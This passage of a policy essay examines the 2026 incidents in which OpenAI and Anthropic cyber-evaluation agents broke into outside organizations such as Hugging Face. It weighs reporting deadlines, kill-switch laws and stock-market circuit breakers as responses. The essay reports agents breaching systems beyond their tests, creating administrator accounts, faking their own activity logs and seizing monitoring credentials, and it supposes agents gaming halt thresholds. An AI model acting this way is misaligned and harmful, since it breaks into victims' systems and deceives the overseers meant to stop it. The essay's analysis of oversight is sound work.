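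On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and kept widening their access until July 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, KQED reported, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

Another alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 Universal Time on July 19. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research machines. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had collected and called the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation of the same attack, and had also come across the name of an OpenAI server.

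OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
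| Break-in | July 11–13 (Hugging Face) | From April (three organizations) |
| Company begins stopping its hacking tests | July 19 | July 23 |
| Company links its agents to the break-in | July 20 | July 23–24 |
| Company tells the victims | July 20 | July 27 (one not yet reached by July 30) |
| Company tells the public | July 21 | July 30 |

Most of the delay came before either company knew it had a victim to warn. Nine days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible. In Anthropic's earliest case, the gap was about three months. Once the companies knew, OpenAI took less than a day to give warning and Anthropic took three days, over a weekend.

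Governments had the news by July 21 and July 30 at the latest, when the companies published it. The European Commission asked both companies for details in October. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, sent the requests after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organization in the EU.

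These times come mainly from the companies and may be inaccurate. The agencies' own timelines of September 11 were wrong, and investigators needed subpoenas to correct them. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the OpenAI incident, but only the period from June 26 to July 13. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they agreed not to look into the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. California's attorney general has opened an investigation. Reuters has since tied OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which agents took over a German website, so the published list of break-ins may also be incomplete.

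### Deadlines that start too late

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

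The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed number of days. A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

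The table below applies these limits to the two incidents. It assumes that each rule covered them, which is doubtful, and that New York's law was already in force.

| Rule | Time allowed | OpenAI's report due | Anthropic's report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after concluding that an incident occurred | July 23 | July 27 |
| EU code of practice, cybersecurity breach | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement | July 25 | July 29 |
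| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | August 4 | August 8 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date | No fixed date |

OpenAI published its news before all three deadlines. Anthropic's July 30 announcement would have met California's deadline but missed the other two, unless the company had already told the authorities privately.

None of the deadlines would have helped Hugging Face, because they all start when the company realizes what has happened. By July 20 the break-in had been over for a week. The FAA's five-minute rule of 2010 addressed a similar problem by counting from a plane's last radio contact. An AI law could likewise count from the first unauthorized connection out of a test environment, which a network log can record.

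If OpenAI had been required to report the June 27 alert within 72 hours, the report would have been due on June 30, eleven days before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is a best case, because the alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, and an official reading the report might have missed the danger, as the on-call staff did. But whoever wrote the report would have had to describe what the agents were doing, and might have asked the team that had seen them on the internet in May.

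### Was there anything to report?

OpenAI may not have had to report the incident under state law. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois share the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk."

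In July, Arnold and Llerena thought all three parts of that last category were uncertain and the increase in risk was the hardest to show. California officials took a similar view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at an August 10 hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold."

The case for reporting has become stronger since then. METR's report, published later in August, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deception. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company would now find it awkward to argue that the incident showed no material increase in risk, although the law sets a high threshold for what counts as a catastrophe.

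The larger problem is that a company has to settle these questions before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this kind of information. The 2001 hijacking procedure had the same weakness, since it applied only once a hijacking was "confirmed."

One proposal would require companies to report unexpected behavior and security failures before anyone is harmed. A company could send a short notice immediately and a full report once the emergency is over. This answers the reasonable objection that paperwork would distract engineers from stopping an attack.

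Who gets the report also matters. On September 11, an Air Force search and rescue office heard that American 77 was missing well before the air defenders did, and had no reason to tell them. Arnold and Llerena worry that a report on an AI incident could likewise stay with a state agency that has limited authority, and they note that some state laws restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of AI. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, but its law does not require the developer to call the organization under attack, even though in July Hugging Face needed OpenAI to call it much more than it needed OpenAI to report to the state.

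OpenAI now agrees that California's SB 53 is too weak. After the incident it asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

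### Who can order a halt

Only OpenAI could have stopped the agents before July 11. On June 27, its staff considered stopping the test and decided against it. The company has since arranged for the most severe alerts to page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page, and it plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems or restart them.

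OpenAI has decided in advance that someone on duty can act without first finding an executive, which resembles the authority President Bush gave to generals in September 2001. An important difference is that a general who was unsure about a plane was supposed to hold fire, whereas OpenAI's staff are supposed to stop the test when they are unsure.

Companies do sometimes pause work on their own systems. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, a model it was about to release, until it had stronger security controls. But companies have commercial reasons to keep going, and outsiders may never learn when a company considered pausing and decided against it.

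The European Commission has had enforcement powers over these models under the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market, have the company withdraw or recall it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stanciuc says formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, at least four months after the companies' disclosures. These powers are for supervising a market, and it would be unfair to expect them to stop an attack in progress.

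They may not cover this case. The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The exemption is easier to claim for the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking than for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved. Customers could already buy access to that model, although the tested version had fewer safeguards.

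No US federal law was written specifically to let an agency order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require leading AI companies to build a shutdown switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). The department could use this power only in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). As of November 23, neither Congress nor California had enacted any of the emergency proposals under discussion, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

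California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but only after a violation has occurred. The AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required companies to keep a kill switch. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war.

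*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the US government could cut off a rogue AI system's electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law, and that a court order is the realistic route if private firms won't act. Courts are slow, and cutting the power might not work anyway, because backup generators and batteries kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

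Colgan and colleagues list six responses in order, with cutting the power last. First, someone has to detect the problem. Then the developer or its cloud provider can disconnect the system from the network, the developer can shut down the model, or the data center's operator can shut down the building. The last two responses are forced disconnection from the internet and then from the power grid. Each step can fail for its own reason. For instance, shutting down the model doesn't help if copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control.

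They also argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, adds that it is unclear what a kill switch would shut off and when using it would be justified. The officers at NEADS would have recognized this difficulty. An order to "shut down the model" could mean ending one experiment, stopping every copy, or cutting off a service that thousands of businesses use. The engineers who received it would have to guess which was meant, or refuse to act until someone explained.

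### How stock markets stop themselves

Stock exchanges have dealt with failures that happen at machine speed for longer than AI companies have. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 1,000 points, or 9 percent, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account of the crash that September.

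At 2:32 p.m. a large investor's computer program started selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program based its pace on trading volume and ignored price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Almost no one wanted to buy the contracts and keep them. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

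At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Nobody could have found the right official in time to order the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

Individual stocks kept falling after the pause. Some traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from where the stock had been shortly before.

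After the crash of 1987, regulators had introduced a rule for halting the whole stock market. It required the Dow to fall 10 percent, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall that large did not stop trading. The flash crash began at 2:32 p.m. Like the hijacking procedure in place in 2001, the rule was designed for an earlier kind of emergency and did not work in the new one.

Regulators added brief halts for individual stocks within weeks, and in 2013 replaced them with the current system:

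- **One stock.** Trading must stay within a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5 percent either way for most large stocks, 10 percent for most others, and wider for cheap stocks. If the price is stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes on every exchange.
- **The whole market.** A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13 percent. Neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day at any hour.

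The halt has to apply everywhere because a stock trades on several exchanges at once. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange used its own mechanism to slow trading in some stocks while other exchanges carried on. Some traders thought this made the crash worse by sending orders to places with even fewer buyers. An AI company that halted its own copy of a model would have the same problem if customers were running other copies.

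The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, during the coronavirus panic, and trading resumed each time. This shows that the mechanism works, though it is harder to tell whether the pauses calmed investors.

Automatic halts have also gone wrong. On August 24, 2015, trading halted 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Many of the halts were in funds that hold baskets of stocks, and the pauses made it harder for traders to value those funds. In January 2016, China introduced a system that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market at 7 percent. It closed the market twice in four days, and regulators suspended it. Traders had probably hurried to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices toward the limit. On June 3, 2024, a fault in the shared system that publishes the price bands set off halts in dozens of American stocks. Screens showed Berkshire Hathaway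 down more than 99 percent.

The closest parallel to OpenAI's failure may be one within a single firm, the trading company Knight Capital. On August 1, 2012, Knight installed new software incorrectly and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but the firm had not set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new software from the machines where it was working. They would have done better to disconnect the system first and look for the cause afterward.

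### What carries over from September 11

A direct line would have helped in July 2026. Hugging Face and OpenAI each had half of the evidence, and once they compared it, they put it together in less than a day. They might have done so on July 17 if OpenAI's staff had called to ask about the attack as well as the safety of their own data. A similar gap existed inside OpenAI between the team that saw agents on the internet in May and the leaders who handled the July 5 outage. An open line like the FAA's Domestic Events Network, shared by AI companies, cloud providers and platforms such as Hugging Face, could close some of these gaps. It would also spread mistakes, as the FAA's network did with the Kentucky governor's plane.

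OpenAI's disclosure did serve as a warning to Anthropic, which was searching its own records within two days and found three break-ins that the victims had either missed or not reported. On September 11, by contrast, Boston Center asked for a warning to other cockpits, but the FAA's Command Center apparently never sent one.

The need to decide in advance who can stop a system also applies to AI incidents, as does the need to check that it has stopped. By July 23 OpenAI's teams had reported that every workload using the family of research models was shut down. On July 29 they found another version of the model and shut it down. Executives who relied on the first report would have been in much the same position as Cheney when he told Rumsfeld that the pilots had their orders. About 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local's account of the METR report, and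 responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. With that much to clean up, confirming that the order was received is not enough. Someone also has to look for agents that are still running, preferably someone who did not carry out the shutdown.

The comparison is weaker on who has the power to stop the system. NORAD's pilots worked for the government, and the difficulty was getting an order to them. A government that wants to stop an AI system has to persuade or compel a private company, which may disagree about the danger and can go to court. Reliable communication between officials and the company would not settle that dispute.

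A halt is also much easier to justify than a shootdown, since it seldom kills anyone and the company can usually restart the system. The German court's objections to killing innocent passengers mostly don't apply. NORAD's generals had good reason to require a hostile act before anyone fired, but a company would be careless to wait for one before pausing a test. Halts may become harder to justify as people come to depend on AI systems, because suddenly stopping a model that helps run a hospital could hurt patients.

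Speed is the difference people mention most, and in this case it is easy to exaggerate. The warnings at OpenAI built up over six weeks, and the agents spent about three days in Hugging Face's systems. These are human delays of the kind the FAA had in 2001. But parts of the attack were fast. After the first confirmed break-in on July 11, it took the agents 26 minutes to share the stolen credentials with one another. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should hear of a problem within 30 minutes and then have another 30 to decide whether it is a false alarm:

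30 minutes + 30 minutes = 60 minutes

So the agents could have finished that step before anyone had to act. OpenAI replies that its new monitoring would have caught them more than a day before they reached Hugging Face. If that is right, an hour would have been enough. An attack that does its damage in seconds, like the flash crash, would leave no time for a person to decide.

The AI case is also harder because the agents may be able to compromise the systems that monitor them. The hijackers could turn off a transponder, but they could not get into the radar at NEADS. On July 19, the agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could falsify the records its operators rely on, or deceive the people who would order a shutdown. The shutdown switch therefore has to work even if the system's own reports show no problem,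 and it should not run on the same network as the agents.

### The case against automatic halts

An automatic switch could stop an AI system when there may be no time for a person to decide, but it will often be triggered by mistake. Agents often do odd but harmless things, and each mistaken halt wastes computing time and annoys the researchers using the system. After enough false alarms, people raise the threshold or find a way around the switch. Companies racing competitors would be under particular pressure to do this.

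Abuse is a more serious worry. A rival, a criminal or a foreign government that learned how to set off the switch could take down a service. Officials could find a reason to shut off a model whose answers they disliked. An agent that knew the threshold could stay just below it. As the Chinese traders showed, a published limit can change behavior in ways its designers did not intend.

These objections are strong against a switch that lets an official shut down a popular public service for as long as they like, but weak against one that pauses a hacking test. If a company has turned off a model's usual safeguards for an experiment and stops it by mistake, the company loses a few hours and no customer notices. OpenAI's tests in July were experiments of this kind. Halting them automatically at any connection to the outside world would have been worth many false alarms.

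Temporary halts like the stock market's are better for public services than a kill switch. Most stock market halts last five or fifteen minutes and end automatically, so a mistaken halt usually does little harm, and trading can resume without anyone admitting a mistake. An AI company could similarly cut an agent's internet access automatically for a short time while leaving the model available to everyone else. Extending the cutoff would require a decision by a named person, and a government order should need a court's approval soon afterward. The rules on who can extend a halt and for how long should be public, but the exact triggers don't need to be published.

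NEADS made a similar distinction on September 11, though without planning to. It launched fighters on a doubtful report but did not pass on an unclear order to shoot.
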